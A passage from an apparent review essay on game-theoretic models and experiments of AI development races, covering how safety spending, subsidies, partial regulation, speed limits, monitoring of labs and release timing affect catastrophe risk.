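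The fixed-budget example can produce either result when d = 100. With four firms of 5 units each, safety spending is 4.6 and the chance of survival is 82 percent. If the four merge into two firms of 10 units each, safety spending rises to 6 and survival to 86 percent. If two of the four close and withdraw their resources, safety spending falls to 3.8 and survival to 79 percent. A policy that reduces the number of developers can therefore help or hurt, depending on what happens to the staff and computers of those that leave.

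### Whose safety counts

In the baseline example, survival depends on the firms' total safety spending, but it might instead depend on the spending of the least careful firm or of the winner alone. To compare these rules fairly, suppose all of them give the same survival probability when the four firms spend equally. Under the two alternative rules, the survival probability is then p(4s), where s is the safety spending of the least careful firm or of the winner. Each firm again has 5 units, and there is no disaster cost.

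| Whose safety counts | Total safety, separate firms | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total | 2 | 67% |
| Each firm has its own independent risk | 2 | 67% |
| The least careful firm's | Any amount from 0 to 4.1 | 0% to 80% |
| The winner's | 4.1 | 80% |

When only the winner's safety counts, a firm can't free-ride on its rivals' safety spending, because it receives the prize only if it wins, and then only its own safety determines whether the prize survives. This raises safety from 2 to 4.1 units. Firms still spend most of their budgets on racing, so safety remains far below the 20 units a coordinator would choose.

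If the least careful firm sets the risk, no firm gains by being more careful than the others, as in Polborn's model. Firms also don't gain by being less careful if the common level is no higher than 4.1 in total, so any level up to that point is an equilibrium. A body with no powers could help by recommending the best equilibrium, because firms that expected the others to follow the recommendation would have no reason to depart from it. Jack Hirshleifer found in 1983 that players provide much more of a public good when the smallest contribution determines the total benefit. Polborn accepts this but shows that competition for a prize weakens the effect.

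Independent risks bring back free-riding. *Safety and performance with competing managers* gives an example with two companies, each of which can take a risk that triples its payoff but has an even chance of leaving both with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. A company that takes the risk alone expects 1.5 and leaves its rival with 0.5, so both are tempted. If both take the risk, the chance of avoiding disaster is one in four, and each expects 0.75. The risks may not be independent if the companies build similar systems. Choi and colleagues find that companies are more likely to release systems too early when their technologies are more closely correlated.

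The rule also affects how rivals respond to a careful firm. When everyone's safety is added together, rivals spend less on safety, contrary to the Harris School article's claim that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. Suppose one of the four firms commits to spending 1.5 on safety instead of 0.5. The other three then cut theirs from 0.5 each to about 0.2, so the total rises only from 2 to 2.1. The careful firm's expected prize falls from 16.7 to 13.3, and each rival's rises to 18.2. When only the winner's safety counts, the rivals do become more careful because they face a slower opponent, but a similar commitment raises their spending only from 1.03 to 1.04 each. At least with these numbers, one firm's commitment brings little benefit under either rule.

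*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early winner-only model, and Bova and colleagues based their study of the Windfall Clause on it. The most capable team is certain to win unless it gives up too much speed for safety. In the earlier example without a clause, where the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of twice its lead. It can do this and still win because the other team also gives up 0.1 of its speed. The trailing team could win by being slightly less careful, but its technology would then have only a 10 percent chance of being safe. Losing is equally good for it, because the leader's technology is twice as likely to be safe and the trailing team values a safe defeat half as much as a safe victory.

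If enmity is 1, a team values losing to a safe winner no more than a disaster. The trailing team then gives up no speed for safety, and the leader can give up only as much as its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) classes this model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static, because the competitors can't revise their choices as the race develops.

### Luck, information and the loser's safety

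In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader knows it will win as long as its performance stays ahead. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager add luck. Two states have different research capabilities, and each gives up some performance for safety. A state's chance of winning depends on its performance lead multiplied by m, which measures how decisive a lead is. With m = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

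More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety improves the odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that don't know their rival's capability. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one that depends almost entirely on luck, though their simulations suggest that risk generally rises as races become more decisive between those extremes.

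Publishing capabilities makes close rivals cut safety, but states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. The second effect is stronger in races with more luck, so those races are safer with public information than with private information. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, the ranking reverses at about m = 6.

The race is never more dangerous when neither state knows its own capability or its rival's than when they do. Without that knowledge, each state thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind, and a state that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to take risks for speed.

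The development of the atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness might change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that more spending would produce a weapon, and the United States sharply increased its funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as the race becoming more decisive. But the war also intensified during those years, and in their model greater enmity also reduces safety, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this case.

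In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. In a second version, the loser's choices also affect the risk, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the contest. This creates a moral hazard, because part of the benefit of a state's caution now comes when its rival wins, an outcome the state values less, and part of the harm from its carelessness falls on a victorious rival.

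The effect can be large. Suppose neither state knows its own capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.44, and enmity is 0.9. In the most decisive race, if only the winner's safety matters, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If the winner's and loser's safety matter equally, the formula gives a safety level of 0.44 and a risk of 56 percent. A regulator who watches only the likely winner could miss much of the danger in a field where losing projects can also cause accidents.

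### Subsidies that backfire

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models competing developers who buy as much computing power as they want and divide it between performance and safety. The paper considers both independent risks and risk from the winner alone. Better performance can make a system harder to keep safe, and a parameter θ measures how much harder.

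When the price of computing power rises for everyone, identical developers buy less of it. This improves safety only if danger grows quickly enough with performance, a rate measured by θ. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19 percent when θ = 0.5 but fall by 29 percent when θ = 2. Higher prices therefore improve safety in this example only when θ is above 1. In the general version, the threshold is the exponent relating safety to computing power divided by the exponent relating performance to computing power.

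A subsidy to one developer can also reduce safety. If θ is not too low, a modest subsidy mostly encourages the developer to build a more powerful system, which is harder to make safe. A very large subsidy increases safety because rivals can hardly compete with the favoured developer, so it can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the probability of avoiding disaster can come as close to 100 percent as desired if each developer also bears a disaster cost. That result assumes a prize of fixed size. A developer that valued performance for its own sake would still have a reason to improve it.

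Helping the most careful developer may not work either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve, provided its rival thinks safety is much easier. When their beliefs are closer, or when every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the rival may do more for safety. Subsidising the developer that expects to suffer more from a disaster can also fail, because its less worried rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the extra risk.

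Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. Their analysis of subsidies focuses on two developers. It shows how a subsidy can go wrong but does not estimate θ for real AI systems.

*Safety and performance with competing managers*, which explains a version of the same model, also shows that when safety becomes cheaper to produce, developers buy more of it and spend more on performance too. Their budgets aren't fixed, so a safer prize leads to more racing, as in the logit contest with separate spending.

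### Weak rules and partial agreements

A coordinator may have authority over only some of the companies that affect safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a general-purpose developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that then adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Each company can improve the model's safety and performance. Customers pay for both, and the companies share the revenue.

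In their simplest example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, which is below the current level. If the developer adds no safety, the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone, and the developer receives 0.2 at no cost. If the developer keeps adding 0.25, it receives 0.25 and pays 0.0625, leaving 0.1875. The developer therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

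With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak rule on the specialist that lowers safety. Rules that apply only to the developer do not lower safety.

Stronger rules on both companies can make both better off. If the developer has to provide safety of 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, each company's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.44, and the product becomes twice as safe. Neither company would invest this much without the rule, because half of the revenue it generates goes to the other. Under the rule, each can count on the other to invest as well.

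The companies in this model are partners with no rivals and face no catastrophe, but a safety body that controls only part of the spending can run into the same problem in a race. Suppose an outside fund gives the four fixed-budget firms 2 units of safety in the baseline example, where everyone's safety counts. The firms respond by moving almost all of their own safety money to the race. Total safety rises only from 2 to 2.1, while race effort rises from 18 to 19.9, so the fund's contribution mostly increases racing. Once the fund provides more than about 2.1 units, the firms have no safety money left to move, and each further unit raises total safety by a full unit.

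An agreement among some of the firms improves survival, but the firm that stays out gains the most. Suppose three of the four firms jointly choose their safety and race effort to maximise their combined expected prize, while the fourth acts alone. The three spend 5 on safety and 10 on the race. The fourth spends its whole budget of 5 on the race and wins one time in three. Survival rises from 67 percent without an agreement to 83 percent. Each member's expected prize rises from 16.7 to 18.5, while the outsider's is 27.8. The outsider would expect only 23.8 if it joined, so the members would have to offer it more than a safer prize to bring it in.

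## Races that run over time: how much safety is lost to faster racing

Contestants in a race that lasts months or years have more choices than those in the static models. They can slow down until they understand the danger better, or let a rival take the first risk and learn from the result. If they have agreed to go slowly, they can also speed up when somebody breaks the agreement.

In a race that runs over time, the hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 0.12, and the chance of having avoided disaster is e^(−0.12), or 89 percent. Going slower prolongs the danger, so it helps only if it lowers the hazard for the rest of the race.

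### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by the economist Li Gan, quantifies this trade-off for three AI labs. As in Gan's model of a single lab, each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months. A lab that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research finishes in 18 months.

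Part of the hazard comes from having a capable system at all, and part comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both parts. A year of this research at the 5 percent share multiplies every later hazard by 0.36. Gan sets the overall hazard level so that a race at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

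If all three labs racing at this speed each took one month longer, the extra knowledge would lower the cumulative hazard more than the extra exposure would raise it, for a net fall of about 0.0825. That would raise each lab's expected payoff by about 8.25 percent, while discounting over the extra month would lower it by only 0.25 percent, so the labs would gain by slowing down together.

A lab that slows down alone makes only its own system safer. This removes a third of the same hazard, a gain of 2.75 percent for the lab. The lab still loses 0.25 percent from discounting, and it loses another 2.5 percent because falling a month behind lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The gain and the losses are equal, so the lab has no reason to change its speed.

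Gan separates these forces by asking how much hazard a month of delay must remove before the labs accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, the threshold is 0.25 percent, just enough to offset discounting. If the labs choose separately but the prize goes to one of them at random, the threshold rises to 0.75 percent. The extra 0.5 percentage points are the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Competing for the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the threshold to 8.25 percent.

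The contest accounts for most of this total partly because of how Gan set up the model. The contest depends on the differences between the labs' arrival dates, and Gan chose its sensitivity to those differences so that the labs would put exactly 50 percent into capability research. At that setting, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as sensitive, the labs would put 8 percent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put in 95 percent, the most they can, and the chance would be 81 percent. Without an estimate of this sensitivity for real labs, the model can't show how fast they would race.

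### When every lab must spend more on safety

The labs in this model choose only how much of their computing power goes to capability research. The share for safety stays at 5 percent unless somebody changes it for all of them. If a safety body raises it to 25 percent, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. They can't raise it further because no computing power is left for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent.

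The chance of catastrophe would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up. In the model, half of the safety knowledge produced at a 5 percent share arrives regardless of the share, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. A fivefold increase in the share therefore makes knowledge grow 0.5 + 0.5 × √5 = 1.62 times as fast. Gan's results for similar increases in the productivity of safety research suggest that the chance of catastrophe would be about 46 percent if capability research stayed at 50 percent. By racing faster, the labs lose about a quarter of the improvement in safety.

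The results for higher productivity measure the offset directly. Here the safety share stays at 5 percent, but each unit of safety research produces more knowledge.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe risk if speed did not change | Capability research the labs choose | Actual catastrophe risk | Safety gain lost to faster racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
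| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the limit) | 44% | 29% |

Most of the safety gain remains in every case. Faster racing offsets part of it because racing is itself dangerous here, unlike in the baseline example.

The labs speed up because there is less danger left for another month of delay to remove. Unlike contestants in the baseline example, they don't speed up because winning is worth more. Speed hurts them only by adding danger, which lowers their chance of survival, so a higher chance of survival raises their gain and their loss from speed in the same proportion.

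Even in this model, the offset does not always occur. If safety research were only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the labs would put 95 percent into capability research, because they would learn too little from a month of delay to justify it. Raising the productivity of safety research from that level to the baseline would slow the race.

### Limiting speed instead

A body that sets the labs' capability research controls the race itself, like the planner in the static models. This power differs from setting the labs' safety share, and the table compares the two using Gan's figures.

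| Arrangement | Safety share | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race with a higher safety share | 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Labs race with a much higher safety share | 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 5% | 35% for the others | 57% |
| Common limit that adds at most 12 months | 5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit with no deadline | 5% | 0.06% | 6% |

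A common speed limit that delays the finish by no more than a year reduces the risk more than a fivefold increase in the safety share does. With no deadline, the speed limit that is best for the labs lengthens the race from 18 to 69 months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and leaves speed to each company.

To enforce either kind of rule, a coordinator would need to see how each lab uses its computing power throughout the race. It would also need to tell safety research from capability research, since a lab could pass off one as the other. Each lab has a strong reason to cheat on a speed limit, because the labs stay level when all of them obey it, and one that secretly speeds up gains the whole lead.

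Gan finds that the labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings right away. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger of a technology they all share, so each would choose the coordinated pace on its own. The coordinator would have to check that labs were publishing everything immediately, because a delay would restore part of the head start. Foreign labs could also use the published findings.

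Foreign rivals also weaken a speed limit. In Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a foreign rival overtakes the domestic labs after about 13.6 months if they adopt the 0.06 percent limit. The lowest common limit that keeps the domestic labs ahead is 0.85 percent, at which the worldwide chance of catastrophe is 72 percent. A coordinator that can slow only some contestants may have to give up most of the limit's safety benefit to keep those contestants ahead.

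### Agreements that enforce themselves

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so labs can't punish a rival that speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety work that neither firm controls raises the safe level of capability at a steady rate, which is slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this level. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

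A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Suppose a firm that develops at full speed raises its own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, so that when two firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk. Racing would add 5 percentage points of growth but expose them to the hazard. If the hazard is constant, they do better by racing when it is below 5 percent a year and by keeping pace with the threshold when it is above.

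A firm that slows down gives up 5 points of growth if its rival slows down in return, but 10 if its rival never does. So if each firm expects the other to race forever, both will race at any hazard up to 10 percent a year, even though both would be better off if they both slowed down once the hazard is above 5 percent.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to this example, with a discount rate of 20 percent a year and payoffs measured in years of current profit. The last column gives the longest time a firm can hide its progress before pacing breaks down.

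| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Payoff from racing forever | Payoff from pacing forever | What the firms can sustain if progress is public | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | 6.7 | Racing, but not permanent pacing | None |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Either | 1.4 years |
| 9% | 5.3 | 6.7 | Either | 9.8 years |
| 12% | 4.5 | 6.7 | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens | No limit |

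At a hazard of 3 percent a year, the firms have a 45 percent chance of disaster within 20 years of racing, yet both prefer racing to pacing. When the hazard is low, the firms race forever because they gain more from growth than they expect to lose from disaster. A members' coordinator would not slow them down, since racing also gives them the higher joint payoff. A public coordinator might, because it would count the harm to everyone else, which the firms ignore.

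Fudenberg and Koh prove that at such low hazards no equilibrium keeps the firms at the safe pace permanently. Their proof that the firms race forever in every equilibrium also requires the firms to discount the future heavily. With the numbers here, the discount rate would have to exceed 47 percent a year.

Between 5 and 10 percent, the firms can slow down without a government. Each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race forever. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that keeps racing is to race too. But if the firms expect each other to race from the start, both will race. A coordinator with no power over spending could help them settle on the better outcome if they could see each other's capabilities and agreed on what was safe.

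An agreement is harder to start once capabilities have passed the threshold, because the firms then have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. If the hazard is 9 percent and the firms are level, waiting is better for both than racing on only if it takes less than about two years. If the hazard is 6 percent, the limit is about seven months.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, pacing would be worth 8.3 years of profit, and even firms facing a 3 percent hazard would prefer it to racing. More productive safety research made the labs in Gan's model race faster, but here it can end the race, because the firms can grow almost as quickly without taking a risk. Fudenberg and Koh take the rate of safety progress as given, so they don't examine whether the firms would pay for that progress.

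### Progress that rivals can't see

An agreement like this works only if a firm soon finds out that its rival has broken it. In another version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that cheats can use that time to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing after finding out. At a 6 percent hazard, pacing breaks down if firms can hide their progress for more than 1.4 years. At a higher hazard, pacing can survive longer concealment because cheating is also more dangerous for the cheater.

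A coordinator could therefore make a slower pace possible just by revealing what firms have built. It would need to see their internal systems, since products on the market show only where each firm was some time ago. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the firms, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In their model, hidden systems bring neither profit nor danger until release. If unreleased systems can also cause a disaster, evaluators would be needed for that reason too, and the formula for the longest hidden period does not include this risk.

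### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Firms may also compete over when to release a finished system. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can each release a system now or test it for one period first. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the damage, but it can withdraw the system, and its rival can still serve the market. One accident therefore doesn't destroy the prize for both firms. But evidence about one system's safety is also evidence about the other's, because the two may have the same faults.

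Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. If both release early, they split the market and each expects to lose 0.05. If testing finds every fault, the two firms together do best by waiting.

A firm may still release early to win customers. Suppose that if both systems turn out to be safe, a firm that releases first keeps 90 percent of the market after its rival follows, while firms that release together get half each. If faults in the two systems are independent, both systems are safe with probability 20 percent, so releasing early is worth 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. This is more than the loss of 0.05 when the rival also releases early but less than the loss of 0.10 when the rival waits, so each firm releases early only if it expects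 the other to. If the correlation between faults is 0.5, both systems are safe with probability 33 percent, and releasing early is worth 0.13. Both firms then release early whatever each expects the other to do.

The opposite problem arises when firms can learn more from a rival's release than from their own tests. Suppose the two systems are certain to have the same faults, the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent, and a test catches an unsafe system 75 percent of the time. The firm that releases first now gets only 60 percent of the market.

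| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from releasing early | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Payoff from waiting | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, because it hopes to learn from the rival's release without releasing early itself. So neither releases early, and each gets 0.07 instead of 0.10. The firms are again free-riding, this time on information rather than safety spending.

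A members' coordinator would solve the free-riding problem by making both firms release early, but people outside the contest may prefer the free-riding. In this example, society does better if both firms wait whenever the harm from an unsafe system is more than about 1.2 times the good a safe one does in one period. Choi and colleagues conclude more generally that neither firm should release early when the harm is very large and both periods matter equally.

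A coordinator that controls timing only needs to observe releases, which are public. It could do more if it also saw the test results, which the firms keep private in the model. In the last example, two independent tests would together miss an unsafe system only 6 percent of the time. If both firms waited and released only after two clean results, their combined payoff would be 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.0625 = 0.36, compared with 0.20 if both release early and 0.14 if each relies on its own test. Sharing test results would therefore give the firms a reason to wait, which would also be better for everyone else.

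All this depends on the prize surviving the first failure. If one unsafe release destroyed the prize for everybody, a firm that had waited would learn of the danger too late to use the information.

### When one release ends the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a fixed cost and takes the prize if the technology is safe. If it is unsafe, deployment causes a disaster and both players suffer the same loss.

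Suppose deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the technology is safe with probability 80 percent. If the prize is V, the leader expects 0.8V − 20 − 10 and the follower expects −20. Both face the same expected disaster loss of 20, so leading is better than following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5. But the leader expects a profit only if the prize exceeds 37.5, and the players' combined expected payoff is positive only if it exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region, because players deploy there despite expecting a net loss. With a prize of 30, for example, the leader expects −6, which is still better than the follower's −20.

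This comparison assumes that one of the players will deploy. If neither does, both get zero, so a player who trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan sets this outcome aside by starting with a race already under way and treating the rival's acceleration as given, so the suicide region doesn't prove the race is unavoidable. A coordinator might stop it by giving each player good reason to believe the other will wait, as with the firms that release early only because they expect their rivals to.

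Tan would instead change the payoffs. If a player whose system caused a disaster had to pay an extra 200, twice the loss each player suffers, neither would deploy until the prize reached 62.5. Guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, or collect it afterwards. Tan therefore proposes that a player lose a deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The formula used to calculate the 200 assumes that the player pays only after a disaster, so it doesn't give the right size for this deposit.

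To run the deposit scheme, a coordinator would need to inspect systems before deployment. To share the prize, it would need to measure the winner's gains and be strong enough to collect the loser's share from the winner.

Monitoring could reduce haste early in this race, because a player who knows that its rival is years from deployment can take its time. Tan argues that the same information could cause a rush near the end, when a player who sees that its rival is about to deploy may release an unsafe system first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, early information helps because a firm that discovers cheating can still respond, but Tan's race ends with the first deployment, after which the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone. Monitoring may therefore fail when it matters most, since three quarters of the hazard in Gan's calibration falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month race. Tan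 recommends combining monitoring with a guaranteed share for the loser, so that the player who is behind has less reason to rush.

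## Experiments on joint investment, racing and risk

Whether a central safety budget would help contestants depends partly on how people behave in the race that follows. The models assume that contestants race harder for a more valuable prize, and that they foresee this when deciding how much to spend on protecting it. The experiments below test the assumptions behind such a budget, but none of them lets a central body set safety spending before a contest.

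### Cooperating first and fighting afterwards

In the closest experiment, *Cooperation and Distributive Conflict* (Bayer, 2016), pairs of people first created a prize together and then fought over it. Each person received 20 points and could invest any number in a joint project, which was worth either 1.6 or 3 times the total investment. After seeing the project's value, both players chose how much effort to spend on claiming it, and each received a share equal to their share of the total effort. The 444 participants, mostly students in Adelaide, played 20 rounds and changed partners at random after each one.

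This is a logit contest with two players and r = 1, so the predicted spending on the fight is a quarter of the project's value for each player. With a multiplier of 3, each point invested adds 3 points to the project, but the investor keeps only 0.75 points after the fight. A selfish player would therefore invest nothing, even though the pair would keep 1.5 points. With a multiplier of 1.6, the pair would keep only 0.8 points for each point invested, so cooperation would make them worse off unless they spent less on the fight than predicted.

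In half of the groups, effort came out of the same 20 points as investment, and in the other half people paid for it separately. Two partners who neither invested nor fought would each have kept 20 points.

| Multiplier | Average profit, effort paid separately | Average profit, one budget for both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 30.3 | 27.8 |

Players invested in every version of the experiment. This lost them money at the lower multiplier and raised their profits by about half at the higher one. At the higher multiplier, each player would have earned 60 if everyone had invested fully and nobody had fought, so they achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

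The participants did not fully foresee the fight. At the lower multiplier they invested too much at first, then cut back by about 0.4 points a round until their losses had almost disappeared. Some of this decline might have happened anyway, since contributions also tend to fall over time in experiments without a contest. Participants who had a single budget for everything did seem to expect a fight, because they held points back for it.

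The assumption about racing held up well. On average, people spent 23 percent of the project's value on the contest at the lower multiplier and 20 percent at the higher one, close to the predicted 25 percent. They put in more effort when the prize was more valuable, in roughly the expected proportion. The prediction about free-riding was less accurate, because people invested a good deal when selfish players would have invested nothing.

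Fighting slightly less hard at the higher multiplier raised the players' earnings. If both players had invested all 20 points and then fought as hard as predicted, each would have ended up with 30. The participants earned a little more than that on average, even though they didn't invest everything.

Bayer tested whether working together makes rivals less aggressive, which would help a safety body, by giving 30 new participants the same contests without the joint project. They fought just as hard as the people who had invested together. People were also no gentler with partners who had invested generously. They spent about a fifth more on the fight for a given prize when they had no profit calculator on the screen.

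The single budget tests what happens when safety and speed compete for the same resources. In theory, there is an equilibrium with a multiplier of 3 where both players invest 10, fight with the other 10 and finish with 30. In practice, players did worse with one budget than with separate ones, because they invested less so that they would not be defenceless later. At the lower multiplier, the single budget reduced their losses. Both differences fall just short of statistical significance at the usual level.

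### Overspending when one contestant wins

Bayer's players divided the project between them, whereas in many contests a single winner takes the whole prize. In those contests, people usually spend more than theory predicts. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, had 81 students compete in groups of three for a prize of 240 points, in a logit contest with r = 1. In theory, each should spend 53.3 points and make an average profit of 26.7. On average, they spent 84.9 and lost 4.8 a round.

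Experience helped the students only a little. In the last 5 of the 25 rounds, their average spending fell to 79.9, almost exactly a third of the prize, so they broke even. Competition had led them to spend the full value of the prize between them, as in an all-pay contest.

One possible reason is that people enjoy winning. Nelson and Ryvkin calculate that students in those last rounds behaved as though a win were worth 120 points more than the 240-point prize. The implications for safety depend on whether this enjoyment grows with the prize. If it is a fixed amount, raising the prize by 3 points raises total effort by 2, and the three contestants keep the remaining point between them, as in the standard model. Coordination would still benefit them, though from a lower starting point. If the enjoyment is always half the prize, the contestants spend the entire increase on effort, and a members'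 coordinator has no reason to buy safety. The experiment can't show which is true because the prize was the same in every round.

In other groups, students could see what earlier movers had spent before making their own choice. Total spending fell from 255 when all three moved together to 206 when they moved one at a time, whereas Hinnosaar's theory predicts a rise from 160 to 189. The theory assumes that the first mover will deter the others by spending heavily, but later movers responded by spending heavily themselves, and first movers learned not to provoke them. Disclosing race spending in stages may therefore reduce it, contrary to the theory.

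Theory seems to predict how spending changes between contests more reliably than how much people spend. *Contests with network-based externalities* (Boosey and Brown) reports an experiment in which a win also helped or harmed some of the losers. Spending changed between versions of the contest in the direction the theory predicted, but people spent considerably more than predicted.

### When spending changes the prize

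Contestants do not necessarily earn more when their own spending enlarges the prize. In *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit*, Hart, Avrahami and Kareev (2016) gave 108 students 96 points each in every one of 16 rounds and matched them with random opponents. Each pair played an all-pay contest for a prize with a basic value of 96. The contest had six versions. In half of them, each point the winner invested added a quarter of a point to the prize. Depending on the version, each point the loser invested added a quarter of a point, took one away or had no effect.

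Students invested an average of 65.4 points per round and won 54.2, so they would have been about 11 points better off not investing. In four of the versions, the average loss was between 13 and 18 points. It was about 6 when both players' investments enlarged the prize, because part of what they spent came back to the winner. It was about 1 when the loser's investment shrank the prize and the winner's had no effect, because students then invested much less.

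The usual all-pay formulas predict an average profit of zero in every version. They apply only approximately here, because in four versions they predict some investments above the limit of 96. Still, the students made a loss on average, and they didn't learn to stay out. Investment rose for the first five rounds and then levelled off. Students raised their next investment by about 14 points on average after a loss and cut it by about 5 after a win.

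Hart and colleagues think the students cared about the total earned by both players, because they invested more when a loser's spending would add to the winner's prize. But selfish players should do that too. When the winner's investment doesn't affect the prize, the formulas predict that selfish players will invest an average of 41 if the loser's spending shrinks the prize, 48 if it has no effect and 57 if it enlarges it. As in Chung's model, the same spending also improved the students' own chances of winning. The result is therefore weak evidence that contestants would pay to protect a prize someone else might win.

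In *All-Pay Auctions with Negative Prize Externalities*, Sacco and Schmutzler studied a prize that grows with a player's own effort but shrinks with rivals' effort. Their experiment represents firms that invest first and then compete on price with identical products. Participants invested more than the equilibrium amount and more than was best for society.

People don't overspend in every all-pay contest. *Damaging Conflict* reports average bids close to equilibrium, with or without a negative externality that in theory shouldn't affect bidding. This fits the earlier result that a disaster cost shared by every contestant doesn't slow an all-pay race. Individual bids, however, clustered around two levels instead of spreading out as the theory predicts.

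Faravelli and Stanca (2014), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, compared all-pay contests with lotteries, and in some of each the bids also funded a public good. People bid more when there was a public good and more in all-pay contests than in lotteries, but the public good raised bids less in all-pay contests. Here too, people competed for the prize and funded the public good with the same payment, so the experiment can't show how they would divide their money between safety and racing.

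### A race between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, based their experiment on a different assumption, that safety slows development. People recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

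The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. After the first round, the 97 participants with a 10 percent maximum chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Both the 105 participants with a 60 percent maximum and the 136 with a 90 percent maximum chose it 56 percent of the time.

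The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. A test of participants' taste for gambles didn't predict their choices in the race either.

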